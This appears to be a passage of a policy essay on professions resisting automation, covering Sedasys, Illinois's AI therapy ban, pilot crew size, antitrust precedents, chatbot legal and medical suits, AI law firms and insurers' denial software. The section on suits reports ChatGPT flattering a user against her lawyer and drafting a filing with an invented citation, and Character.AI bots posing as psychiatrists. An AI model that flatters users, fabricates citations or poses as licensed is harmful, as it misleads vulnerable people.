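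In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers recommended that the FDA approve Sedasys, a computer-assisted system for propofol sedation. The FDA refused in 2010, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine before the panel and welcomed the refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, including too little safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness.

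The FDA then asked for data that included anaesthesiologists in the comparison group. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports the company's complaint that the agency had never raised this before. Comparing the machine with nurse-led sedation shows whether it improves care for patients who would not have had a specialist anyway, while comparing it with anaesthesiologists shows what patients would lose if a clinic used it to replace them. The company hoped to sell the machine for both purposes, so the FDA's request was reasonable, but it came late.

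The company appealed but later withdrew its appeal, so the FDA cancelled a hearing set for December 2011 (FDA, 2011). The agency approved the machine in May 2013, three years after Europe and Canada did.

### The conditions on Sedasys, and its sales

The FDA's approval gave anaesthesiologists much of the protection they wanted. The machine was approved only for fairly healthy adults having one of the two examinations. Users had to complete training designed by anaesthesia experts. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available, and the company had to write this requirement into its contract with every facility. The FDA gave its own safety reason: the trial had shown unintended deep sedation, and nobody had yet tested whether the training solved the problem.

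The company could get the on-site requirement removed through two further studies. The first would enrol 866 patients and check whether staff responded to the machine's alarms. A single confirmed failure could keep the requirement in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients to show, with 99% confidence, that a specialist had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. It would fail if two patients needed rescue. Veeva's *SEDASYS Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* records that the first study enrolled only 51 patients.

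Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* estimated the US market at 15 million procedures. Press reports put the machine's price at about $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with up to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. Yet only a handful of American hospitals bought the machine after its launch in October 2014, according to NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

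The campaign probably caused part of the four-year delay between the panel's recommendation and the approval, although the FDA had its own doubts about the trial. It may also have encouraged the on-site requirement, which reduced the savings. A hospital could meet the requirement fairly easily, because it already employed anaesthesiologists and one could cover several rooms. A separate endoscopy clinic with no anaesthesiologist would have had to hire one, even though the machine was supposed to make that unnecessary.

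Other reasons for the poor sales had little to do with the campaign. American insurers usually pay for anaesthesia separately, so when a clinic replaced the specialist with the machine, the clinic paid for the machine but much of the saving went to the insurer. In 2015 Medicare stopped charging patients a share of the anaesthesia cost for screening colonoscopies, which gave them less reason to want a cheaper method. The machine could provide only light to moderate sedation, whereas a specialist could sedate patients more deeply.

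The company also had its own problems. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records that a recall in the most serious class began in May 2015. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions the anaesthesiologists' resistance, slow sales and a wider restructuring of the medical device business. In AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, a spokesperson said only that the company wanted to focus on other devices.

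On balance, the campaign and the FDA's caution shrank an already small market, and the way insurers paid for sedation caused most of the remaining damage. A company that still expected millions of procedures a year would have had a strong reason to finish the studies that could lift the restriction.

Anaesthesiologists told the public that a machine could not match a trained specialist's care. The deep-sedation results partly support this claim. But *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) reports research in which anaesthesia itself added risk and cost to colonoscopy. Lighter sedation without a specialist, which would have earned anaesthesiologists nothing, may therefore have been the safest choice for a healthy patient.

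### Therapists and the Illinois law

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members provide much of the state's therapy, campaigned for the law. Supporters told the public that untrained, unlicensed chatbots were giving dangerous advice to people in distress.

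The Act forbids companies to offer or advertise therapy in Illinois, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it. Therapists may also use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

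Supporters had evidence for their claim. In 2025 Stanford researchers told several chatbots that they had just lost a job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. One therapy chatbot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers without addressing the hint of suicide. This example shows that a therapy chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but not how often this happens or whether it is more common than serious mistakes by therapists.

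But the same year, researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average over four weeks, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. They compared the chatbot with no treatment, so the trial does not show that it can replace a therapist. However, many people who want therapy are on a waiting list or can't afford it.

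The Act bans therapeutic communication by AI regardless of evidence or supervision, so an Illinois clinic could not offer its clients a program like Therabot even if a therapist read every message. In this respect, the Act is stricter than the FDA was with Sedasys. The ban protects patients from bad chatbots, but it also protects therapists from competition with effective ones.

Companies responded to the Act before the state had announced a fine. Slingshot AI blocked Illinois users from its therapy app Ash and encouraged them to complain to their legislators. Earkick kept its app available but stopped describing it as a counsellor. Companies can comply by changing a label, and people in Illinois can still discuss a divorce or a panic attack with a general-purpose chatbot that never claims to be a therapist. The department depends largely on complaints, and users who like such a chatbot are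 unlikely to complain.

Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier, with fines of up to $15,000. California followed in October 2025 with a narrower rule that bars AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence but doesn't stop them from giving the same advice. Utah had instead chosen in spring 2025 to allow mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data.

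### The campaign for a third crew member

The unions now defend the two-pilot cockpit, but it became standard after they lost an earlier campaign to keep a third crew member. Until the mid-1960s, American rules required airliners above a fixed weight to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. The government then replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload on each new aircraft. Boeing designed its 737 for two pilots, and the government certified it that way in 1967.

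The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argued that airlines should keep a third person in the cockpit to watch for other aircraft, handle emergencies and catch the pilots' mistakes. It also had jobs to protect, because by then the third crew member was often a pilot early in their career. For a while the union won through its contracts. United Airlines flew its 737s with three pilots for more than a decade, and pilots at Wien Air Alaska went on strike for nearly two years over the issue.

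In early 1981 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) threatened a nationwide stoppage, but called it off when the Reagan administration agreed to appoint a task force on crew size. The union promised to accept the task force's findings. Airlines had already flown smaller jets with two pilots for years, so the task force could compare their safety record with that of three-person crews. In July it concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners and that a third crew member would not make them safer.

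Boeing changed its new 767 to a two-pilot design, and the 747 followed in 1989. The flight engineer gradually disappeared as airlines retired older aircraft. The campaign had delayed the change on some routes by about fifteen years. Flying has become much safer since, for many reasons, so removing the flight engineer evidently did not cause the disaster the union had feared. This doesn't prove that one pilot would be enough, because the two remaining pilots could still check each other's work, and one could take over if the other fell ill.

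### What the winners had in common

| Campaign | Claim to the public | Evidence | Members' stake | Who decided | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in the cruise | No system can replace a second pilot | Safety study found equivalence unproven | Long-haul jobs; their own lives | EASA | Rule intact since the 2021 plan became public |
| Sedasys | A machine cannot match a specialist's care | Better oxygen levels, but more deep sedation | Fees for routine sedation | FDA, then buyers | Off the market since 2016 |
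| Illinois therapy law | Chatbots endanger people in distress | Some dangerous answers; one promising trial | Clients and fees | State legislature | In force since August 2025 |
| Third crew member | A third person prevents accidents | Two-pilot jets already had a good record | Entry-level cockpit jobs | Presidential task force | Lost in 1981 after long delay |

In the three successful campaigns, an official body could keep the product off the market or restrict its use, so the pilots and anaesthesiologists did not have to win over every airline or hospital. By contrast, Utah's medical board could only advise the state about Doctronic, and the state rejected its advice. But an official decision can also go against a profession, as the one ALPA had asked for did in 1981.

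The main difference in 1981 was that two-pilot jets had carried passengers for years, so the task force had a record to examine. Nobody has such a record for single-pilot cruise, partly because the rules forbid it. A ban justified by uncertainty can thus prevent people from gathering the evidence that would reduce that uncertainty. EASA's plan to test new equipment with two pilots on board avoids this problem, as does a trial in which doctors approve every decision the software makes. The Illinois law has no comparable way to gather evidence, so the legislature may have to rely on results from other states.

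Campaigns also benefited when the danger was easy to picture. Most people can imagine an airliner whose only awake pilot has collapsed. Propofol became notorious in June 2009, when it killed the singer Michael Jackson, while the FDA was still considering Sedasys. Such cases expose regulators to blame if they approve something that goes wrong. Patients who cannot afford a therapist, or who put off a colonoscopy because of its price, are less visible, and no regulator has to explain at a hearing what happened to them. This favours the group that wants to keep a person in the role, even if delay does more harm overall.

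Organisation seems to get a group a hearing, but the outcome then depends more on the evidence and on who opposes the group. Pilots are few, belong to strong unions and can ground an airline, which helps to explain how quickly they reached legislators. But ALPA had the same advantages in 1981 and still lost. Social workers are far more numerous and cannot stop much by striking, yet they obtained the strictest of these rules within one legislative session.

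The commercial case for automation probably explains the campaigns' outcomes better than any other factor. Airlines could save a salary on every flight by removing the third crew member, and manufacturers had already designed aircraft for a crew of two. Single-pilot cruise saves little unless working-time rules change too, and Sedasys saved money mainly for insurers. The two campaigns that succeeded on technical grounds therefore faced opponents with limited reason to keep fighting. This pattern is worth checking against other cases, since it rests on only four, chosen because they are well known.

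By that reasoning, the Illinois law is the most at risk of the three. A therapy chatbot costs very little per conversation, demand is high, and companies can reach users directly, without selling to a hospital or an airline. The pilots' position looks safer for now, but it could also weaken if regulators allowed longer working days for two-pilot crews, since airlines would then have much more to gain.

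## Where courts and states overrule the professions

Pilots, anaesthesiologists and therapists kept people in their roles by persuading a public body to act. A profession could also try to do this alone, for example through an ethics code that bars members from working with autonomous AI. In the United States that could be illegal, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a code counts as an agreement when competitors adopt it together and punish colleagues for breaking it.

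### Doctors, lawyers and the Sherman Act

In the late 1930s, government employees in Washington had a nonprofit health plan, Group Health. Members paid in advance, and the plan paid its doctors a salary, which the American Medical Association's ethics code opposed. Prosecutors charged the AMA and its Washington affiliate with conspiring to obstruct the plan. They said the two societies had threatened its doctors with expulsion, kept colleagues from consulting them and pressed hospitals to refuse their patients. A jury convicted both, and Time reported fines of $2,500 and $1,500.

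In *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions for obstructing Group Health, a health plan. The Court reasoned that Group Health was a business and that doctors had no more right than anyone else to obstruct it, so it did not decide whether practising medicine is a trade. The trial judge had told the jury that reasonable rules to maintain medical standards would be lawful, even if they indirectly hurt the plan, provided they were "not calculated to restrain Group Health". The Court also refused the AMA the exemption that federal law gives to labour disputes, because the AMA represented independent practitioners who wanted nobody to work for the plan at all. Pilots' unions, which do represent employees, have more freedom to defend jobs collectively.

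Lawyers tried a broader defence in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), where a county bar argued that the Sherman Act did not cover a learned profession, whose goal is service and not profit. A couple buying a house in Virginia had needed a lawyer to check the seller's title, and found none who would charge less than the county bar's minimum fee. The State Bar had warned that habitually charging less would raise a presumption of misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the county bar's argument and pointed to a State Bar report that opened with the complaint that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession". But the Court also said in a footnote that treating professions exactly like other businesses would be unrealistic, and engineers soon tried to rely on that footnote.

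### The engineers' safety defence

The 1964 ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) barred members from quoting prices that clients could use to compare engineers. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation and only then negotiate a fee. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

The government sued in 1972, and NSPE defended the rule on grounds of safety. It argued that an economical design takes more work than a wasteful one, so an engineer who won a job with the lowest fee would be tempted to skimp on that work and leave the client with a costlier or more dangerous structure. The argument is plausible, because engineers' fees were about 5% of construction costs but their decisions determined 50% to 80% of those costs. A client who got 10% off the fee would save 0.5% of construction costs, and would lose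 that saving if a hurried design made the parts the engineer specified 1% more expensive.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a trial judge could ban the society's rule against competitive bidding without first deciding whether bidding had ever led to unsafe work. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the judge could. Under the "rule of reason", judges decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already settled that. The society's rule could protect safety only by keeping fees up, so its defence confirmed the government's case. Stevens called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

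The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the danger of bad engineering did not exempt NSPE's ban on competitive bidding from the Act. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, it reasoned, and an exemption for everything dangerous would practically repeal the Act. The Court did not find that bidding was safe, and clients could still put quality before price. Individual engineers could also independently refuse to quote a fee before they understood the job. NSPE's mistake was to make the choice between quality and price for every client. Stevens left room for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, but the order barred NSPE from adopting any official opinion that competitive bidding is unethical. Harry Blackmun, one of two justices who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, thought some rules that limit competition might still be important to a profession.

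Congress could legally set rules for choosing engineers that NSPE could not. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) notes that the Brooks Act requires federal agencies to choose engineers for their competence and qualifications, at a fair and reasonable price. Congress passed the act in 1972, the same year the government sued NSPE for imposing a similar method on everyone.

### When a licensing board is immune

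The Sherman Act does not apply to a state that restricts competition as a matter of its own policy. State statutes are therefore exempt, as are the rules a state's supreme court makes for lawyers when it acts as a legislator. Licensing boards are harder to classify, because they exercise state power but practitioners often run them.

The leading case is about teeth whitening. Dentists in North Carolina earned substantial fees from it until non-dentists began to offer it for less. The dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about possible harm. By law, six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. State law did not say whether whitening was dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop, many with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also advised shopping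 malls to consider expelling the non-dentists, who then left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, ruled against North Carolina's dental board and found plenty of evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board claimed the state's immunity from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that a board controlled by active practitioners has this immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises how the board applies that policy. The supervisor must not practise in the same market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must be able to veto or change them. An official who could intervene but never reviews the board's decisions does not meet this requirement.

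The justices wrote that ethical standards can blend with a profession's self-interest "in a way difficult even for market participants to discern", and they did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Principled resistance to AI is hard to tell from protection of income for the same reason. The Court required that somebody without a stake in the decision check it, so it did not have to judge anyone's motives.

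### Could a profession ban autonomous AI?

If a medical association barred its members from working with any company whose AI treats patients autonomously, the closest precedent after Group Health would be *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, in which chiropractors challenged another AMA rule. For years, that rule had treated professional association with chiropractors as unethical. In 1987 a federal judge accepted that the AMA was genuinely concerned about unscientific care but ruled against it, partly because it had not shown that a milder measure, such as educating the public, would have been inadequate. An appeals court agreed in 1990.

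An association that banned work with autonomous AI would probably face the same objection, since it could instead publish test results or require members to tell patients about the software. Much would depend on how the rule is worded and who adopts it.

| Version of the rule | Closest precedent | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor refuses to use autonomous AI | Engineers who independently decline to quote | Very low |
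| Members must tell patients when AI makes a decision | Rules that help customers choose | Low |
| Members must judge any AI output they sign | Reasonable standards, as in the 1943 jury instruction | Fairly low |
| Members may not work with companies that use autonomous AI | Group Health; the chiropractors | High |
| Members must charge a minimum fee for checking AI | Goldfarb | Very high |
| A board of practitioners orders AI companies to stop, unsupervised | Teeth whitening | High |
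| The legislature bans autonomous AI | State immunity | None under the Sherman Act |

The duty to judge what one signs is the most useful of these for a profession that wants to keep people in charge. It governs members' conduct and leaves an outside company free to sell its product. It would become riskier if the association also persuaded hospitals to reject anything without a member's signature, because that requirement would work as a boycott. It would look even worse if the duty applied only to software that members do not own.

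The safety argument is weakest as a defence of a total ban. Under the engineers' case, an association cannot simply argue that patients would make dangerous choices if doctors let them use autonomous AI. *Wilk* allowed a narrow defence based on concern for patient care, but the concern had to be objectively reasonable, and that would be harder to show as the evidence for a particular system improved.

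Associations can still ask legislators for the same ban, even for selfish reasons, because antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government. The AMA would take much less legal risk by campaigning for a state law against autonomous prescribing than by expelling members who take part. In practice, antitrust law moves the decision to officials, who may refuse to protect the profession, as Utah's did.

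### Unauthorised practice of law

Lawyers already have such protection. Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, except for people who represent themselves. States define the practice of law differently, but most definitions include applying the law to a particular person's situation. Someone who publishes a guide to divorce therefore needs no licence, but would usually need one to advise a reader about her own divorce. Chatbots give this kind of individual advice for about the price of the guide.

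These laws have varied in strictness and purpose. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that in 1842 New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court said the restriction protected litigants from the mistakes of "pretenders". In 1917 Illinois also banned corporations from practising law, after companies began competing with lawyers for routine work outside the courtroom. The earlier Illinois law seems to have mainly protected litigants, while the 1917 ban also shielded lawyers from powerful rivals.

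The threat of enforcement can be enough to stop an AI service. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after its founder said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. But a bar committee of practising lawyers that sends such warnings without state supervision resembles the dentists' board. The North Carolina State Bar filed a brief supporting that board, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, filed its own. Later in 2015 the State Bar and LegalZoom settled a separate dispute. LegalZoom could keep selling documents in the state if a lawyer licensed there reviewed its blank templates, but nobody had to review each customer's completed document.

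### Suits against chatbots

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, pending in a federal court in Illinois, is among the first cases to test these laws against a chatbot. According to the insurer Nippon Life, a woman who had settled a disability claim asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her she had signed away that right. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers. Nippon says she then used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one of which contained an invented citation.

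OpenAI argues that ChatGPT helps people without lawyers get access to justice, but that it lacks the knowledge and intent needed to abet wrongdoing. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not the chatbot, and that the company must answer for how it trained its product. OpenAI's two claims are compatible, since a book of legal forms is also useful and has no intent, though Kalish thinks they are inconsistent. OpenAI's harder problem is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a customer's letters and tell her that her lawyer is wrong.

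The plaintiff is also odd for this kind of law, because Illinois restricted legal practice to protect clients from bad advice, and here the client's opponent is suing over the cost of answering her. That cost is real, and Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people who represent themselves. But a court would need to know how those people would have fared without AI, which that percentage does not show.

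Patients and a state have made similar claims about medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who say ChatGPT in effect practised medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure drug. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Ruttenberg's *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026) reports that the state sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over bots that posed as psychiatrists. Pennsylvania may have the easiest case, because falsely claiming to be a psychiatrist is deceptive even if the advice is good. The other two suits would hold OpenAI to a professional's duties even though ChatGPT never claimed to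 have a licence.

A 2025 New York Senate bill, S7263, would have made a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, even if users were told they were talking to a machine. A company facing that liability would probably block many questions about law and health, including those its chatbot answers well. The FTC took a narrower approach with DoNotPay, punishing false claims without reserving legal work for lawyers. The company paid $193,000 to settle charges that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer.

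### Utah and Arizona open the market

State supreme courts, which regulate lawyers in most of the country, can also loosen the rules. Besides banning unlicensed practice, nearly every state bars people who aren't lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. In those states, a software company therefore cannot buy a firm, put the firm's lawyers in charge of an AI service and keep the profits.

In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, in which it can waive both restrictions for approved companies. These companies must report data on their services and on complaints. Utah also has a separate, general AI sandbox, which Banta (2026) describes in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* as a way to learn which rules AI needs. Arizona's Supreme Court went further by abolishing the ban on outside ownership from 2021. Outsiders may own a licensed "alternative business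 structure" if a lawyer is responsible for compliance, though the firm still needs authorised people to practise law.

By 2025 Arizona had licensed more than 100 of these firms, while Utah's sandbox had shrunk to about a dozen participants after the court restricted it to services that reach people who lack legal help. In 2022 California's legislature limited the State Bar's work on a similar sandbox, and the American Bar Association's delegates reaffirmed their opposition to outside ownership, arguing that investors might influence a lawyer's judgment.

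The available data do not show the harm that opponents predicted. In 2022 David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford studied the early participants in both states and found no sign of substantial harm to consumers. Utah's reports also recorded few complaints relative to the number of services. This is decent evidence about outside ownership but weak evidence about AI, because few participants offered software that gave advice without a lawyer. Complaints are also a poor measure of legal quality, because a tenant who never learns that she had a good defence against eviction will not complain that the software missed it.

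Independent lawyers could find such errors by grading a random sample of the advice. After its waiver for AI prescription renewals, Utah moved in this direction in medicine by adding outside evaluators to its clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### England's AI law firms

England and Wales have a more open legal market. Only a few legal activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation, and anyone may give other legal advice, except in areas such as immigration. A 2007 statute also lets non-lawyers own law firms. An AI company there needs a licence for fewer services and can get one more easily.

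In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, its first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) adds that the firm acts only for claimants and charges £2 a letter. The regulator checked how the firm controls quality, protects confidentiality and handles conflicts of interest. The software may not propose case law, which prevents the fabricated citations that have embarrassed many lawyers. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

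The SRA says Garfield is "not autonomous" because it takes a step only when the client approves. But the client is usually not a lawyer, so this approval does not supply a qualified person's judgment. The £2 fee for a letter would cover only two minutes of a solicitor's time at £60 an hour. The firm supervises and monitors the work, more closely in the initial phase, but if solicitors do not read each letter, the software is autonomous in the sense that it acts without a qualified person's judgment on each one. England has in effect let a solicitor be responsible for work that perhaps no solicitor has judged.

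Garfield, an AI law firm, won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Its client was a freelance consultant who was owed about £7,000. The firm's software prepared four witness statements and the trial documents, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. Her opponent had a conventional law firm throughout. The judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed a counterclaim. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work and that it cost her less than $1,000. A human barrister presented the case, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*. One victory is weak evidence of quality, since she may have had a strong claim, but it shows that such a firm can take a contested case to trial.

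Another firm, Lawfairy, charges £149 to tell people which British visa route fits their situation. It uses fixed rules to decide, and generative AI only for the interface. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss client whose human adviser had prepared his application under the wrong category. The software identified the right one, and a solicitor then found further problems and took the application to approval. The example, which comes from the company, supports both sides, because the software corrected a person's error but a person was still needed for what the rules did not cover.

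More firms are following. Conclusive Legal, which calls itself "human first", offers fixed-price litigation with AI (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). A European firm, whose AI agents do most of the preparation, plans to apply for an English licence next year (Hilborne, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, 2026). The profession has not tried to stop them. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, called Garfield's approval "a significant milestone" but insisted on safeguards and on solicitors' accountability (Law Society of Ireland, *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law*, 2025).

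### Access and protection

The first argument for loosening the rules is that many people have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without software, many of them would have to guess or give up a claim. A business owed £500 has little reason to hire a solicitor for £1,000, but may well pay £2 for a letter written by software.

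The bar replies that bad legal advice can be worse than none. A person who misses a deadline or signs away a right often cannot undo it, and few clients can recognise poor advice in time. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and loyalty, and can lose their licences for breaching those duties. Meritless filings also burden judges and opponents. These are good reasons to require insurance, confidentiality and someone who answers for mistakes, but weaker reasons to require that a lawyer do the work. Garfield's clients get most of these protections without a lawyer drafting each document.

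A strict ban on unlicensed legal advice could even leave clients with less protection. As with the Illinois therapy law, people could still ask a general-purpose chatbot. If the ban drives out only the companies that openly offer legal help, people who cannot afford a lawyer will be left with a chatbot that has no named solicitor and no insurance to cover them.

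## Insurers and employers that override professionals

An insurer or an employer can overrule a doctor without changing any law. The doctor keeps the licence and stays responsible for the patient, but the insurer or employer in effect decides the treatment. This happened long before AI. In 1977, Lois Wickline's surgeon wanted to keep her in a California hospital for eight more days after operations on the arteries of her leg. The state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, agreed to pay for four. She went home after four, and surgeons later had to amputate the leg. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), an appeals court held that the programme was not liable and said that a doctor who accepts a payer's limit without protest remains responsible for the patient's care.

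Insurers often set such limits through prior authorization, in which they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024 just in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. That volume gives insurers a strong reason to use software.

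### nH Predict and the length of a stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older patients spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long they will need to stay. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020, but naviHealth also works for other insurers. According to a lawsuit summarised in The Hospitalist, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients to estimate the ideal length of stay and a discharge date.

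Such a forecast describes what happened to similar people. Medicare coverage depends on whether the individual patient needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide. A patient whose wound becomes infected in the third week may still qualify long after most similar patients have gone home.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts the news site STAT's findings on how naviHealth staff used software that forecast the length of patients' stays. The company told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the software. The STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, whose forecast was 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer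 stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer qualified.

For a forecast of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. No clinician can predict recovery that precisely. If the target applied to a case manager's average, one patient could stay past the forecast if another left before it, but the manager would still have a reason to treat each extra day as a problem.

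UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage and calls it a tool for planning care. In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, may approve care but not deny it. It says that coordinators who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's records and decide.

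Only a doctor can deny coverage, which in principle is a good design for assistive AI. But a coordinator working to a target date has a reason to refer patients once they pass it, and the doctor then sees a file that already contains the forecast. UnitedHealth has not published how often doctors approved longer stays than the software had projected, which is the figure needed to judge whether their review was nominal.

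### What successful appeals can show

Critics of nH Predict often point out that insurers reverse nearly all the denials that patients appeal. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. A July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) gives UnitedHealthcare's reversal rate as 99.7%.

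The 95% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Out of 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of these and won about 21. Nobody re-examined the other 98. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of the denials were mistaken. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a relative who can handle the paperwork. Some reversals may also reflect new medical records that the first reviewer never saw. Even so, 17% of the denials forced sick people to appeal for care that Medicare covers.

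These reversals concern admission to a facility, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when coverage should end, so they don't measure the software's accuracy either. NaviHealth denied a larger share of admission requests (14%) than insurers that handled requests themselves (11%), but its patients may have differed.

A broader comparison is also hard to interpret. Healthcare Dive reports, citing a 2024 Senate investigation, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, the years in which it began using naviHealth. That category includes inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, for which UnitedHealthcare later denied 66% of requests, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But naviHealth does not use nH Predict for these hospitals, according to a sworn declaration that the patients suing naviHealth did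 not rebut, so an insurer can evidently refuse expensive care without this software.

### The promise of a physician

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that nH Predict had replaced doctors in denying care. A federal judge dismissed several of their claims because Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) explains that the surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it. They survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

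This claim gives human judgment only narrow protection, because an insurer might escape it if it never promised that a physician would be involved, or if it rewrote its documents to mention software.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated its coordinators, and whether it designed the software to replace doctors. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. On 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The court had not yet ruled on whether doctors or software made the decisions.

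### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, doctors did sign the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a Cigna program that compared the billing code for a test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was not among them, the program queued the claim for a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

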